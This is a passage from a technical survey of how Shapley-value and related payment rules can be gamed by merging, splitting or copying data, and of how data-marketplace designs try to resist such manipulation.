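Basteck and Huettner turn the first and last of these cases into two conditions on payment rules. Let v be the true value function and w the one that results when a group M manipulates it. The group has only reallocated value internally if

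$$w(M)=v(M)\quad\text{and}\quad w(S\cup T)-w(S)=v(S\cup T)-v(S)$$

for every set S of members and every set T of outsiders. A rule is reallocation-proof if no such change raises the group's total payment. Weak coalitional monotonicity, which Zhou introduced in 1991, covers underreporting. If w differs from v only because w(M) is lower, the group's total payment must not be higher under w.

Their main theorem is that, for any number of players other than two, the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that gives null players nothing and meets both conditions. The two conditions replace linearity, the Shapley axiom that is hardest to defend on grounds of fairness. The theorem excludes two-player games because every efficient rule is reallocation-proof in them.

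Other rules meet some of the requirements. Dividing the total equally is reallocation-proof, but it gives null players a share. The nucleolus meets every requirement except reallocation-proofness. It protects against groups that might leave but not, as the Shapley value does, against groups that stay and misdescribe their own work.

Equal division, which ignores individual contributions, is the only efficient and symmetric rule that protects against the middle case, in which the managers distort an outsider's contribution. Suppose that everyone except player i could rearrange credit in any way without changing their joint payment. Then i's payment could depend only on what i produces alone, what the others produce without i, and what everyone produces together. For any three such numbers, there is a game with the same numbers in which all the players are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency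 require that i receive an equal share.

The same limits apply when people use Shapley values to explain a model's predictions, with the model's input features as the players. Basteck and Huettner imagine a drug company whose model predicts patients' health from their treatments and personal characteristics. The company can't make the treatments look more important as a group by shifting credit from one treatment to another, but it could by changing how the treatments appear to interact with characteristics such as weight.

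### When two players act as one

Two players who merge bring their resources together or not at all. An outsider can no longer join just one of them, so its marginal contributions change and reallocation-proofness does not apply. Whether the merger pays depends on how the outsider affects the pair. For players i, j and k, write v(ij) for the value of i and j together, and let

$$\Delta=\bigl[v(ijk)-v(ik)-v(jk)+v(k)\bigr]-\bigl[v(ij)-v(i)-v(j)\bigr].$$

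The first bracket is the extra value that i and j create by working together when k is present, and the second is that extra value when k is absent. The difference, Δ, arises only when all three players are present, so the Shapley value divides it equally among them, giving i and j two thirds. If i and j merge, there are only two players, and the merged player gets half of Δ. Merging therefore changes the pair's combined credit by −Δ/6. In the earlier three-skill project where all three skills are necessary, Δ is 1, so merging lowers the pair's credit by 1/6. In the one where k needs a partner but either i or j will do, Δ is −1, so merging raises it by 1/6. In the advertising example, Δ is 3, so search and email would lose half a point by merging.

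*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) extends this test to games of any size and to a wider family of rules based on arrival orders. Segal treats a merger as a combination of two contracts. One lets player i keep player j's resource out of use, and the other lets i use the resource but not withhold it from j.

A collusion contract can leave the colluders worse off. *Collusion Properties of Values* (Haller, 1994) studies voting games in which two players sign either a proxy agreement, which works much like a merger, or an association agreement, under which each brings the other along whenever it takes part. A proxy agreement lowers the pair's combined Shapley value in some weighted voting games. An association agreement lowers it even when every player has one vote, if the quota is high enough. For example, if a decision needs all three of A, B and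 C, then A and B have a combined Shapley value of 2/3. If they sign an association agreement, this drops to 1/3, because C then needs only one of them and neither can block the decision by staying away. Haller found that neither agreement ever changes the pair's combined Banzhaf value.

### Lehrer's axiom

Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, made this neutrality an axiom, 2-efficiency: a merged pair receives the sum of its members' separate payments. The raw Banzhaf value satisfies it because, for any set S of the other players, i's partner j is absent half the time and present half the time. On average, i then adds

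$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(S\cup i)-v(S)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(S\cup ij)-v(S\cup j)\bigr].$$

Adding the matching expression for j cancels every term in which only one of i and j is present, leaving v(S ∪ ij) − v(S), the marginal contribution of the merged player. Under the Shapley value the terms don't cancel, because j is more likely to have arrived already when S is large.

Lehrer's axiom nearly determines the rule. In a two-player game, both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value split the gain from cooperation equally. If a rule does this and satisfies the axiom, its payments in larger games are fixed. With three players, merging each pair in turn gives the totals for all three pairs, which determine the individual payments. When a project worth 1 needs all three players, each merged pair gets 1/2, so each player gets 1/4. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*,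 proves that the equal split need not be assumed if the rule also pays a player who adds the same amount to every set exactly that amount.

The axiom covers a merger of two players, or a split into two, but not a merger of three, which is why three of the four necessary owners in the earlier example could gain by merging. If A and B merge first, the pair gets the sum of their two payments, as the axiom requires. But with only three players left, C's value also rises, from 1/8 to 1/4, and C brings this larger amount when it joins the pair. Each merger preserves the total of the two players who merge, but it can change what everyone else receives. Similarly, if an owner splits in two and then splits one of the halves again, the second split preserves the total of that half but can change what the other half receives.

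### Neutrality costs part of the payout

The three payments of 1/4 leave a quarter of the project's value unpaid. Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proved that no rule that always pays out the full value can both pay null players nothing and make collusion pointless. Cho and Ju (2016), in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, proved a version of this result for association agreements, and the argument is short for three players.

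Three projects are each worth 1. The first needs A, B and C, the second needs only B and C, and the third needs only A and C. If A and B sign an association agreement, all three become the same project, one that succeeds when C takes part with either A or B. A neutral rule gives A and B the same total before and after the agreement, so their total must be the same in all three original projects. B receives that whole total in the second project, where A is not needed, and A receives it in the third. C's only partner therefore receives the same amount whether that partner is A or B, and the same holds for the only partner of A or of B.

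Call these amounts a, b and c, where a is what A's partner earns, b is what B's partner earns and c is what C's partner earns. In the project that needs only B and C, B earns c and C earns b, so b + c = 1. The other two-person projects give a + c = 1 and a + b = 1, so each amount is 1/2. Every pair must then receive 1/2 in the project that needs all three players. The payments to the three pairs add up to 3/2, which counts each player twice, so the three players receive 3/4 in total instead of 1.

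Cho and Ju also show that the conflict disappears exactly when the network of possible deals has no loops. Suppose A can make deals with B, and B with C, but A and C have no contact. One suitable rule pays C what it can earn alone, B what B and C can earn together minus C's pay, and A the rest. Similar rules give the rest to B or to C, and any average of the three also works. But in a project that needs only B and C, an equal average pays B 2/3 and C 1/3, although both are indispensable. And if A and C find a way to deal directly, the network has a loop and no suitable rule exists.

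### Preventing only mergers or only splits

Since full neutrality is unattainable, a payer might try to prevent only profitable merging or only profitable splitting. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, call a rule merging-proof if a group never gains by becoming one player, and splitting-proof if a player never gains by dividing into several. They prove that no efficient rule that ignores players' names is both merging-proof and splitting-proof.

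A rule that divides the whole total based only on what each set of players produces cannot prevent both profitable mergers and profitable splits. Suppose one did, so that merging or splitting never changed a group's combined share, and let the total be 6. If four identical players produce 1 each alone and 6 only when all are present, each receives 1.5. If three of them merge, the merged player produces 3 alone and must receive 4.5. Three identical players who produce 2 each receive 2 each, so if two of them merge, the merged player produces 4 alone and must receive 4. Now let players 1 and 2 produce 1 each alone but 4 together, and let player 3 add 2 to any set. If players 1 and 2 merge, they produce 4 alone and must receive 4, so each of the three players must receive 2 before any merger. If players 2 and 3 merge instead, they produce 3 alone and must receive 4.5, which is more than the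 4 they receive separately.

Preventing either merging or splitting alone is easy if the payer accepts that some group could earn more by leaving. Equal division, for example, is merging-proof. If the payments must lie in the core, where no group could earn more by leaving, neither merging nor splitting can be prevented in general. Suppose two players can produce 2 each alone and 5 together, and each gets 2.5. One of them then splits into three identities, any two of which can still produce 2. Every pair must now receive at least 2, so the three identities get at least 3 in total, more than the 2.5 the player received before.

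In convex games, where a player's marginal contribution grows as the set it joins grows, the Dutta–Ray rule is merging-proof. This rule picks the most equal division in the core. If every player produces something alone, a splitting-proof rule exists too. It orders players by how much the full group would lose without them, from smallest loss to largest, and pays each one what it adds to those before it. Tied players take turns at each position, and the rule averages the results.

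Knudsen and Østerdal use a convex game to show that the Shapley value is not merging-proof. Each of four players produces 1 alone, any two produce 3, any three produce 6, and all four produce 9. All three rules pay each player 2.25, so two players who do not merge get 4.5 in total.

| Rule | Two players, separate | The same two, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta–Ray | 4.5 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 4.5 | 4.67 |
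| Splitting-proof rule | 4.5 | 6 |

Read from right to left, the table shows the result of splitting. An owner with the resources of two players would raise its pay from 3 to 4.5 under Dutta–Ray. Under the splitting-proof rule it would lose a quarter of its pay, but two honest firms would have a strong reason to merge. Neither rule's guarantee extends to overlapping data, where marginal contributions shrink as sets grow.

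### Paying others to turn up or stay away

A player's credit also depends on who else takes part. *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Brînduşescu, 2019) studies games in which each player has a reliability, the probability that it participates, and the value of a set of players is the expected value of the members who participate. An attacker with a limited budget pays other players to change their reliability to lower one target's Shapley value. In a removal attack, the attacker pays a fixed price to reduce a player's reliability to zero, while in a fractional attack the price is proportional to the change.

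One of their applications is credit for scientific papers, under two definitions of value. Under full credit, a set of authors earns a paper's whole score if it includes at least one of the paper's authors. Under full obligation, it must include all of them. If every author is certain to participate, the Shapley value gives each an equal share under both definitions. But if one of a paper's two authors is certain to participate and the other has a reliability of 1/2, the certain author gets 3/4 of the paper's score under full credit and 1/4 under full obligation.

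The attacker should therefore use opposite strategies in the two games. Under full credit, removing a co-author can only help the target, so the attacker pays co-authors to be more reliable. In the two-author example, raising the co-author's reliability to 1 cuts the target's credit from 3/4 to 1/2 and doubles the co-author's, so the co-author might accept a very small payment. Under full obligation, the attacker pays co-authors to stay away, which reduces both the joint value and the co-authors' own credit.

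When every paper has two authors, the best fractional attack is easy to find in both games. The attacker ranks the target's co-authors by the score of the papers they share with the target, divided by the cost of changing the co-author's reliability, and works down the list until the budget runs out. When papers can have more authors, finding the best removal attack under full obligation is NP-hard, even though the Shapley value is easy to calculate. Removing one co-author eliminates the target's credit for every paper they share, and these sets of papers overlap, so the attacker has to find the combination of co-authors that covers the most credit within the budget.

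The same study looks at social networks, where the value of a set of people is the number of people in it or directly connected to it. Removing someone never lowers the target's score, because it can only increase the number of people whom the target alone reaches. If everyone is connected to everyone else, or if the target is the hub of a star-shaped network, the best fractional attack raises the most reliable players to certainty first. In a ring, the best attack follows one of four fixed orders, and the attacker should sometimes pay a person two steps away before paying both of the target's neighbours.

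In weighted voting, an organiser may be able to decide who plays. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, give the example of six players with weights 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and a quota of 8. A player of weight 2 has a raw Banzhaf value of 1/4. Deleting a player of weight 3 lowers it to 3/16, but deleting another player of weight 2 leaves it at 1/4.

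They prove that deciding whether an organiser can lower a player's Banzhaf value by deleting a limited number of others is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that require searching over many options and solving a hard counting problem for each one. A year earlier, Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024) had proved the same for adding players, for both the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices. They argue that this level of hardness protects voting bodies better than ordinary NP-hardness, because modern solvers handle many NP-hard problems well. As with splitting, though, the proofs use enormous weights, and an organiser who wants to delete one member of a small council can try each in turn.

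### What a fixed list of players prevents

Opening a new account requires a list of players that can grow, but two players can get the effect of merging while both names stay on the list. Under a proxy contract, one partner hands its resources to the other and becomes a null player, which earns nothing and doesn't affect anyone else's Shapley value. Similarly, paying a voter never to turn up has the same effect as deleting that voter.

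An owner can split its data even when the list of players is fixed, if it has an accomplice. Suppose that a payer has verified three people: an owner, an honest rival and a friend of the owner who has nothing to contribute. The project needs all the data that the owner and the rival hold, so each receives 1/2. If the owner gives the friend part of its data, the project needs all three people, and the owner and the friend receive 2/3 between them. Reallocation-proofness doesn't prevent this, because the rival's marginal contribution to the owner alone has dropped from 1 to 0. Identity checks make the split more expensive, since the owner needs a real person for every extra share, and that person may ask for a cut or keep the money.

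## Copied data in a data marketplace

Copying a file is easier than paying rivals to stay away, which takes money, or handing part of the data to a friend, who must be trustworthy. Copies are also hard to police, because honest suppliers often hold overlapping data. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) designed a platform for selling data and noticed that Shapley payments would reward copying on it. They proposed withholding money from sellers whose data looks alike. Other researchers have since tried different weights, entry fees and a new way of measuring what data is worth. Each solution can leave honest sellers with similar data worse off, some far more than others.

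### How the marketplace works

The sellers supply data streams, such as minute-by-minute counts of the people in a shop. Buyers arrive one at a time, each with something to predict. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a logistics company that wants to forecast demand for the goods it stores. The company can't tell in advance which streams would help, but it knows what forecasting errors cost it. So it bids for accuracy rather than for data, offering perhaps $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement. The platform trains a model on the streams and gives the buyer only the predictions, so the buyer can't resell the data.

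The platform sets a price per point before it sees the bid. A buyer who bids at least that price gets predictions from the full data. If the bid is lower, the platform first degrades the data by adding noise or blanking out entries, and the lower the bid, the more it degrades them. Let G(z) be the improvement in accuracy that a bid of z brings. A buyer who bids b pays

$$b\,G(b)-\int_0^b G(z)\,dz,$$

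a rule that comes from the economist Roger Myerson's 1981 work on auctions. Under this rule, no buyer can do better than to bid what a point of accuracy is really worth to it. Suppose that the price is $1,000, that the full data improves the forecast by 4 points, and that the improvement grows in proportion to the bid until the bid reaches the price. A company that values a point at $500 and bids $500 gets 2 points, worth $1,000 to it, and pays $500. If it bids $1,000 instead, it gets all 4 points, worth $2,000, but it also pays $2,000 and gains nothing. If it bids $250, it gets 1 point, worth $500, and pays $125, so it gains $375 rather than $500.

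The platform then divides the buyer's payment among the sellers in proportion to their Shapley values. Each data stream is a player, and the value of a set of streams is the accuracy of a model that uses only those streams. A seller with several streams counts as several players, so listing multiple streams does not look unusual. Before the next buyer arrives, the platform adjusts its price, favouring prices that would have earned more from past buyers.

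A seller can earn more by copying its data here, as in the earlier game with identical data. If a buyer pays $2,000 and two sellers offer identical streams, one of them can raise its pay from $1,000 to $1,333 by uploading its stream again under another name.

### A penalty for similar data

Because a platform that doesn't know who its sellers are can't both pay out all the revenue and make copying pointless, Agarwal and colleagues give up paying out everything. If φ_m is the Shapley share of stream m, their rule pays

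$$\psi_m=\phi_m\,\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{j\ne m}s(m,j)\Bigr),$$

where s(m, j) is the similarity between streams m and j on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1 means that they are identical. One possible measure is cosine similarity, which treats each stream as a long list of numbers and compares the directions in which the two lists point.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that setting the constant λ to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, is enough to cancel the gain from copying, apart from small errors because the platform estimates the Shapley values by sampling. With this constant, the penalty halves a stream's payment once for each other identical stream on the platform. An owner with k identical streams receives k Shapley shares, none larger than its honest share. This is because a copy adds what the original would have added if it arrives before the other copies, and nothing if it arrives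 later. The penalty multiplies each share by 1/2^(k−1), so the owner's total is at most k/2^(k−1) times its honest payment. This limit is 1 times the honest payment for two streams, 3/4 for three and 1/2 for four.

The same penalty applies to honest sellers. Suppose two shops on the same street collect their data independently, and their streams are equally useful and have a similarity of 0.95. Each would get $1,000 of the buyer's $2,000 under the plain Shapley value. The penalty multiplies this by 2^(−0.95), or about 0.52, so each shop gets $518 and the remaining $965 goes to neither. Ten honest sellers with identical streams would get less than $4 in total.

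Cosine similarity can make unrelated streams look similar. Visitor counts are never negative, so two unrelated streams of them score well above 0, and about 0.5 if each stream's average equals its standard deviation. Ten unrelated sellers with such streams would together lose 96% of the revenue. The choice of similarity measure therefore matters a great deal, and the platform can avoid this loss by subtracting each stream's average before comparing them.

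The penalty also lets a seller hurt a competitor. Two sellers with identical streams receive $500 each from the buyer's $2,000. If one uploads a copy, each of the three identities receives $167. The copier's total falls from $500 to $333, but its rival's falls from $500 to $167. A seller who wants to drive the other out of the market might accept that loss.

A seller can also raise its payment without an extra identity by adding noise to its data, because the guarantee covers only exact copies. In the earlier example of ten honest sellers with identical streams, if one seller adds enough noise to lower its similarity with each of the others from 1 to 0.9, its penalty shrinks and its payment rises by a factor of 2^0.9, or about 1.87, provided that the noise doesn't make its stream less useful.

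A gentler penalty would not stop copying. Agarwal and colleagues considered every rule that multiplies a seller's Shapley share by some factor f(x) that depends on its total similarity x to the other streams. They prove that such a rule makes copying pointless exactly when

$$(c+1)\,f(x+c)\le f(x)$$

for every x and every number c of extra copies. For a single extra copy, this means that the factor has to fall by at least half whenever the total similarity rises by 1. In a market with many overlapping sellers, an extra identity nearly doubles the copier's Shapley share, so nothing less than halving would cancel the gain.

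### Why copying pays when returns diminish

How much a copier can gain depends on how quickly extra data loses its value. Han and colleagues study submodular games, in which a player's marginal contribution never increases as the set it joins grows. Training data often behaves this way, since the ten-thousandth photograph of a cat improves a model less than the tenth.

The Shapley value averages what each player adds when the players arrive in random order. If an owner submits several copies of its data, only the first copy to arrive adds anything. With k identities and n − 1 rivals, an average of (n − 1)/(k + 1) rivals arrive before that first copy. Submitting more copies therefore makes the owner's data arrive earlier on average, when there is less data for it to overlap with.

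To compare payment rules, Han and colleagues write z_c for the owner's average marginal contribution to groups of c rivals. In a submodular game, z_0 is the largest of these averages and each later one is no larger than the one before. The total payment to an owner with k identities is then a weighted sum,

$$\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\alpha_c^{(k)}\,z_c,$$

in which copying changes only the weights. For the Shapley and raw Banzhaf values the weights are

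$$\frac{k}{n+k-1}\binom{n-1}{c}\Big/\binom{n+k-2}{c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k}{2^{\,n+k-2}}\binom{n-1}{c}.$$

For leave-one-out, all the weights are zero as soon as there are two identities.

In one example with an owner and two rivals, the owner's data adds 3 on its own, 2 on average alongside one rival, and 1 alongside both. The Shapley value weights each of these numbers by 1/3, so the owner receives 2. If the owner adds a second identity with the same data, the weights on its combined payment become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the payment rises to 7/3. The Banzhaf weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 with one or two identities, so the payment stays at 2. A third identity multiplies all the Banzhaf weights by 3/4, which reduces the payment to 3/2.

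| Rule | One identity | Two | Three | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2 | 2.33 | 2.5 | close to 3 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | close to 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust Shapley | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.8 | close to 0 |

Under the Shapley value, each extra copy raises the owner's total or leaves it unchanged, and the first copy raises it most. The total never exceeds what the owner's data would be worth alone, which is 3 in this example, so the manipulation gain can't exceed 1.5. The owner of the X-ray images in the earlier example has data worth 6 alone and earns 4.5 without copying, so the limit there is 6/4.5, or about 1.33.

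Han and colleagues prove that a semivalue makes copying pointless in every submodular game exactly when, for every number of identities k and every group size p,

$$\sum_{c=0}^{p}\alpha_c^{(1)}\ \ge\ \sum_{c=0}^{p}\alpha_c^{(k)}.$$

Copying must never increase the total weight on groups of p or fewer rivals, for any p. An owner adds most to small groups, so shifting weight towards them raises its pay. In the example, the Shapley value fails this test at p = 0, where copying raises the weight from 1/3 to 1/2.

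The condition can also be used to repair a rule. The Robust Shapley value, in the last row of the table, keeps the Shapley weights for middle-sized and large groups and gives every smaller group the same weight as a middle-sized one. Under this rule, copying never raises an owner's total, but the honest owner in the example earns 1.5 instead of 2.

These rules also limit the gain from slightly altered copies. If each altered copy adds at most a small amount ε when another copy is already present, and is otherwise as useful as an exact copy, an owner with k identities gains at most kε more than it would with exact copies.

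Han and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to predict forest type from map data and to recognise objects in two collections of small photographs. They began each trial with three to five honest players and one copier, then gradually increased the number of copies. Average marginal contributions did fall as groups grew. The copier's share of the total payout rose under the Shapley value in every setting, while the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values were robust to copying. Leave-one-out gave erratic results because it relies on a single comparison between two models and training is partly random.

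They plotted the copier's share of the payout and assumed it followed the same trend as the payment. That isn't always true. In the X-ray example, a second account raises the owner's share of the Banzhaf total but not the owner's raw payment.

### The least that honest sellers must lose

The penalty and the alternative weights all withhold money from honest sellers with identical data, and the least that any rule must withhold to prevent gains from copying can be calculated. Suppose n sellers hold the same data, worth 1 in total, and the platform pays each of them g(n) based only on the data it receives. If one seller uploads a second copy, the platform receives n + 1 identical streams and pays g(n + 1) for each. The seller gains nothing by copying only if 2g(n + 1) is no more than g(n), so each additional seller with the same data must at least halve everyone's pay. Since a lone seller receives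 at most 1, each of n sellers receives at most 1/2^(n−1), and together they receive at most n/2^(n−1).

The raw Banzhaf value pays this maximum. The table shows how much of the value each rule pays to honest sellers of identical data.

| Rule | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 5 sellers | 10 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (copying pays) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Raw Banzhaf | 100% | 75% | 31% | 2% |
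| Robust Shapley | 100% | 50% | 17% | 0.8% |
| Similarity penalty | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With two sellers, a payment rule can remove the gain from copying without reducing anyone's payment, but with ten, every such rule pays honest sellers almost nothing. A platform can do better only if it charges for each identity or has evidence beyond the data itself, such as records of who had the data first or signs that several accounts belong to the same seller.

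### Making every account buy a model

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) describes a market in which every seller is also a buyer, so each identity has to pay. For example, hospitals might pool patient records to train a diagnostic model that they will all use. Each participant submits its training data and a test set that defines the task it wants the model to do. It also deposits a fee proportional to the gap between the accuracy it can reach with its own data and perfect accuracy. The market refunds the part of the fee for improvement that the joint model didn't deliver, so each participant pays for the improvement it received.

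These payments form a pot, which the platform divides by Shapley shares. Where all participants have the same task, the value function is

$$v(S)=G(S)+\sum_{j\in S}\bigl[G(S)-G(\{j\})\bigr],$$

where G(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the data of the participants in S. The value of a set is thus the accuracy of its joint model plus the improvement that each member gets from it. An owner who opens a second account has to buy the joint model a second time, although it already has it.

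Ohrimenko and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. One participant has images of 0s and 8s, the other has 2s and 8s, and both want a model that can tell 0, 2 and 8 apart. Ideally, each would reach an accuracy of 2/3 alone and 1 with the joint model. Each therefore pays 1/3 into the pot and receives half of it, so nobody gains or loses money. If the owner of the 2s opens a second account, that account pays another 1/3 and the pot grows to 1. The owner's two accounts together pay 2/3 but still receive only half the pot, so the owner loses 1/6. Every further copy adds 1/6 to the loss.

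If the value function were accuracy, the owner's share would grow from 1/2 to 11/18 with four copies. In the trained models, the copier's combined share also rose with each copy when the value function was accuracy, but it stayed equal to the honest participant's with the new function.

Their proof that copying is never profitable assumes that the participants' data is complementary, so that each participant adds at least as much when others are present as it would alone. This is the opposite of the diminishing returns that Han and colleagues assume. The assumption isn't always necessary, since the digits have diminishing returns and copying still loses money there. But without it, copying can be profitable. Suppose A and B hold the same data, which is enough for perfect accuracy, and C reaches only 1/2 alone. Only C gains from the joint model, so C pays 1/2, and each of the three receives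 a third of that payment, or 1/6. If A opens a second account, that account pays nothing, because A's data already gives perfect accuracy. A's total rises to 2/9, a manipulation gain of 1.33. The owners of the best data pay the lowest fee and have the most to gain from selling their data twice.

Owners may also be able to choose a task for which they pay no fee. In Ohrimenko and colleagues' second version of the market, participants want different models, and the condition used to prove this version safe assumes that a copy pays the same fee as the original. In the digits example, the copier's second account could ask for a model that only tells 2s from 8s. The copier's own data can already do this, so the account pays no fee. If the honest participant's data scores 1/2 on this extra task, the copier's combined share of the pot rises from 1/2 to 5/8, and the copier makes a profit of 1/12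 at the honest participant's expense.

Honest participants with similar data fare better here than under the similarity penalty, because the platform pays out the whole pot. If the second account in the digits example belonged to a different hospital, the two hospitals with 2s and 8s would each pay a net 1/12, and each would get a model about 33 percentage points more accurate. Sellers who want money and have no use for the model lose out. For example, a shop that sells its visitor counts may have nothing to forecast, so it would have to invent a task to take part.

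Like the other rules, this one assumes that copies don't change the model. Ohrimenko and colleagues tested this with ten participants, each holding 1,000 images of a different digit, and let one of them submit up to 50 copies. Overall accuracy fell only slightly. Accuracy on 0s also fell slightly when the 4s were copied, so other people's copying may slightly reduce the accuracy buyers get.

### Paying only for what the model uses

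Another approach is to change the value function so that a copy has no value from the start. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) does this for regression markets, where buyers want to predict a number, such as tomorrow's power output. Sellers supply features (columns of data that might help), and the model's prediction is a weighted sum of them.

The platform trains one model on all the features. To value a smaller set, it has to fill in values for the missing features, which it can do in two ways. The observational method uses values that usually accompany the features present. If a copy is present and the original is missing, the original can be inferred almost exactly from the copy, so the copy earns credit even if the model gives it no weight. An owner with k of k + 1 equally informative features then collects k/(k + 1) of the revenue,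 as before.

The interventional method fills in missing features with values from their usual range, regardless of the features that are present, so a feature can earn credit only through its own weight in the model. Falconer and colleagues define a copy as the original plus random noise unrelated to the quantity the buyer wants to predict. Such a copy is less accurate than the original and adds no information, so with enough data the model gives it a weight of zero. The copy then earns nothing and nobody else's payment changes, a property Falconer and colleagues call strict robustness. Under weak robustness, which the similarity penalty and the Banzhaf value offer, the copier can't gain but can still reduce its rivals' pay out of spite.

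The test used simulated hourly output from nine wind farms in South Carolina between 2007 and 2013. One farm bought data to improve its forecasts for the next hour, and another tried to sell its data five times, as the original and four copies. The sellers' data reduced the buyer's forecasting error score by 13.3% on new data, however many copies there were. Copying raised the farm's share of the revenue from an ordinary one to the largest under the observational method, but didn't change its payment under the interventional method. The Banzhaf value left the payment unchanged after one copy and lowered it after more. The farm was paid far less under the similarity penalty than under the other rules, since nearby wind farms naturally produce similar data.

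However, the proof relies on the noise. Suppose A and B honestly hold the same feature and A uploads an exact copy. The three columns are then identical, and the market's model starts from the same expectation about every weight, so it gives them equal weights. Since the method pays out the whole revenue and treats equal players equally, A collects two thirds. A copier would therefore do better to leave the noise out.

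Honest sellers can earn nothing under this method if their data is a poorer version of someone else's. If two weather stations stand in the same field and one records what the other does plus some random error, the worse station looks exactly like a noisy copy. It gets no weight in the model and no money, although it could nearly replace the better station if that one shut down. In the wind-farm test, switching to the interventional method moved revenue to one farm, mostly from another with correlated output. Falconer and colleagues had already removed two farms from the market because their data largely repeated the buyer's own.

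When features are strongly correlated, the weights become unreliable, and small samples can give two similar sellers very different payments by chance. This problem fades as data accumulates. But the method takes much less computation than the observational one, and it pays most to the sellers whose absence would most degrade the running model, which encourages them to keep their data flowing.

### Choosing whose data to sell

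All these rules divide the revenue after the platform has decided which data to use for each buyer. Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury (2026) point out in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* that this decision can matter more than the payment rule. If two sellers, A and B, hold equally good data and a buyer needs data from only one of them, the platform earns the same whether it uses A's data, B's or both. A's Shapley share is the whole payment if the platform uses only A's data, nothing if it uses only B's, and half if it uses both.

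A platform that breaks such ties at random would again reward copying. An owner with k of the k + 1 identical streams would win with probability k/(k + 1), which equals the owner's share under the Shapley value.

Joseph and colleagues propose that the platform guarantee each seller a minimum payment and maximize its revenue subject to those guarantees. They prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard even if all buyers are of one type and all the minimums are equal. If extra data brings diminishing returns, a fast method can find an approximate plan. Its revenue may fall short of the best possible, and its payments short of the guaranteed minimums, by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of sellers.

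A guaranteed minimum payment would protect honest sellers whose data resembles other sellers' data, because the other remedies tend to pay them little. But if the platform guarantees it to every account, an owner with three accounts can collect it three times, even under a payment rule that gives copies nothing. Joseph and colleagues leave strategic sellers to future work. Until someone solves that problem, the guarantee would be safe only on a platform that knows which accounts share an owner.

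## Data suppliers that divide into shell companies

A supplier can gain without copying data by dividing it between two subsidiaries that share no records. Remedies that detect repeated data can't catch this. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove when the supplier gains from it and propose a rule under which it never does, though the rule makes copying easier.

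### Paying for whole datasets

The attack works against the group Shapley value, which treats each supplier's whole dataset as one player. The value of a set of suppliers is the performance of a model trained on their combined data, and the Shapley formula is unchanged. Payers like this method because it requires training far fewer models than valuing each record separately. Five suppliers with 100 records each form 32 sets, while their 500 records form 2⁵⁰⁰.

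One use is copyright. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose that a developer share the revenue from each generated work x among the owners of its training data. The value of a set S of owners is

$$v(S)=\log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)},$$

where p_S(x) is the probability that a model trained on their data would produce x, and p_∅(x) is the same probability for a model trained only on public-domain material. Each owner's royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values set to zero. Suppose that painter A's work makes an image 4 times as likely, painter B's makes it twice as likely, and both together make it 16 times as likely. In powers of two, the values are 2, 1 and 4. The Shapley values are then 2.5 and 1.5, so A receives 62.5% and B 37.5%.

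Wang and colleagues tested Shapley royalty shares on paintings by four artists, the logos of four brands and five collections of text. The owner whose data most resembled the output generally received the largest share. When they asked for a Coca-Cola or DHL logo, which none of the four brands had supplied, the shares were nearly equal. The shares always divide the full payment, even when the output draws on no particular owner's data. If they stayed equal after one brand split into three accounts, that brand would hold three of the six accounts and collect half of such payments instead of a quarter.

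Wang and colleagues list splitting, merging and copying as problems for future work. They also suggest that other semivalues might suit royalties, since efficiency matters little when the payer uses only the ratios between values. But using ratios means dividing each value by the total, and this normalisation removes the Banzhaf value's protection against a supplier using extra names.

### Why learning curves reward splitting

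Let Ū(s) be the expected performance of a model trained on s records drawn at random from a common source, and let g(s) = Ū(s+1) − Ū(s) be what one more record then adds. Lee and colleagues prove that a supplier who divides its dataset in two raises its expected total under the group Shapley value if, for every s,

$$g(s)-g(s+1)>g(s+1)-g(s+2).$$

This means that the third difference of Ū is positive, which happens when the benefit of each extra record falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Economists call this condition prudence. Many learning curves have this shape, since a model usually gains a lot from its first data and then its performance levels off gradually.

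Suppose suppliers A and B each hold two batches of similar records, and a buyer pays $1 for every percentage point by which the model beats guessing. Each row of the table shows a different learning curve, and the four batches together earn $30 under every curve. If both suppliers are honest, each receives $15. The last column shows B's total if it sells each batch through a separate company.

| Learning curve | 1st batch adds | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | B under one name | B under two names |
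|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off gradually | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| Slows at a steady rate | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Levels off abruptly | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 15 | 14.67 |
| Starts slowly | 2 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 15 | 12 |

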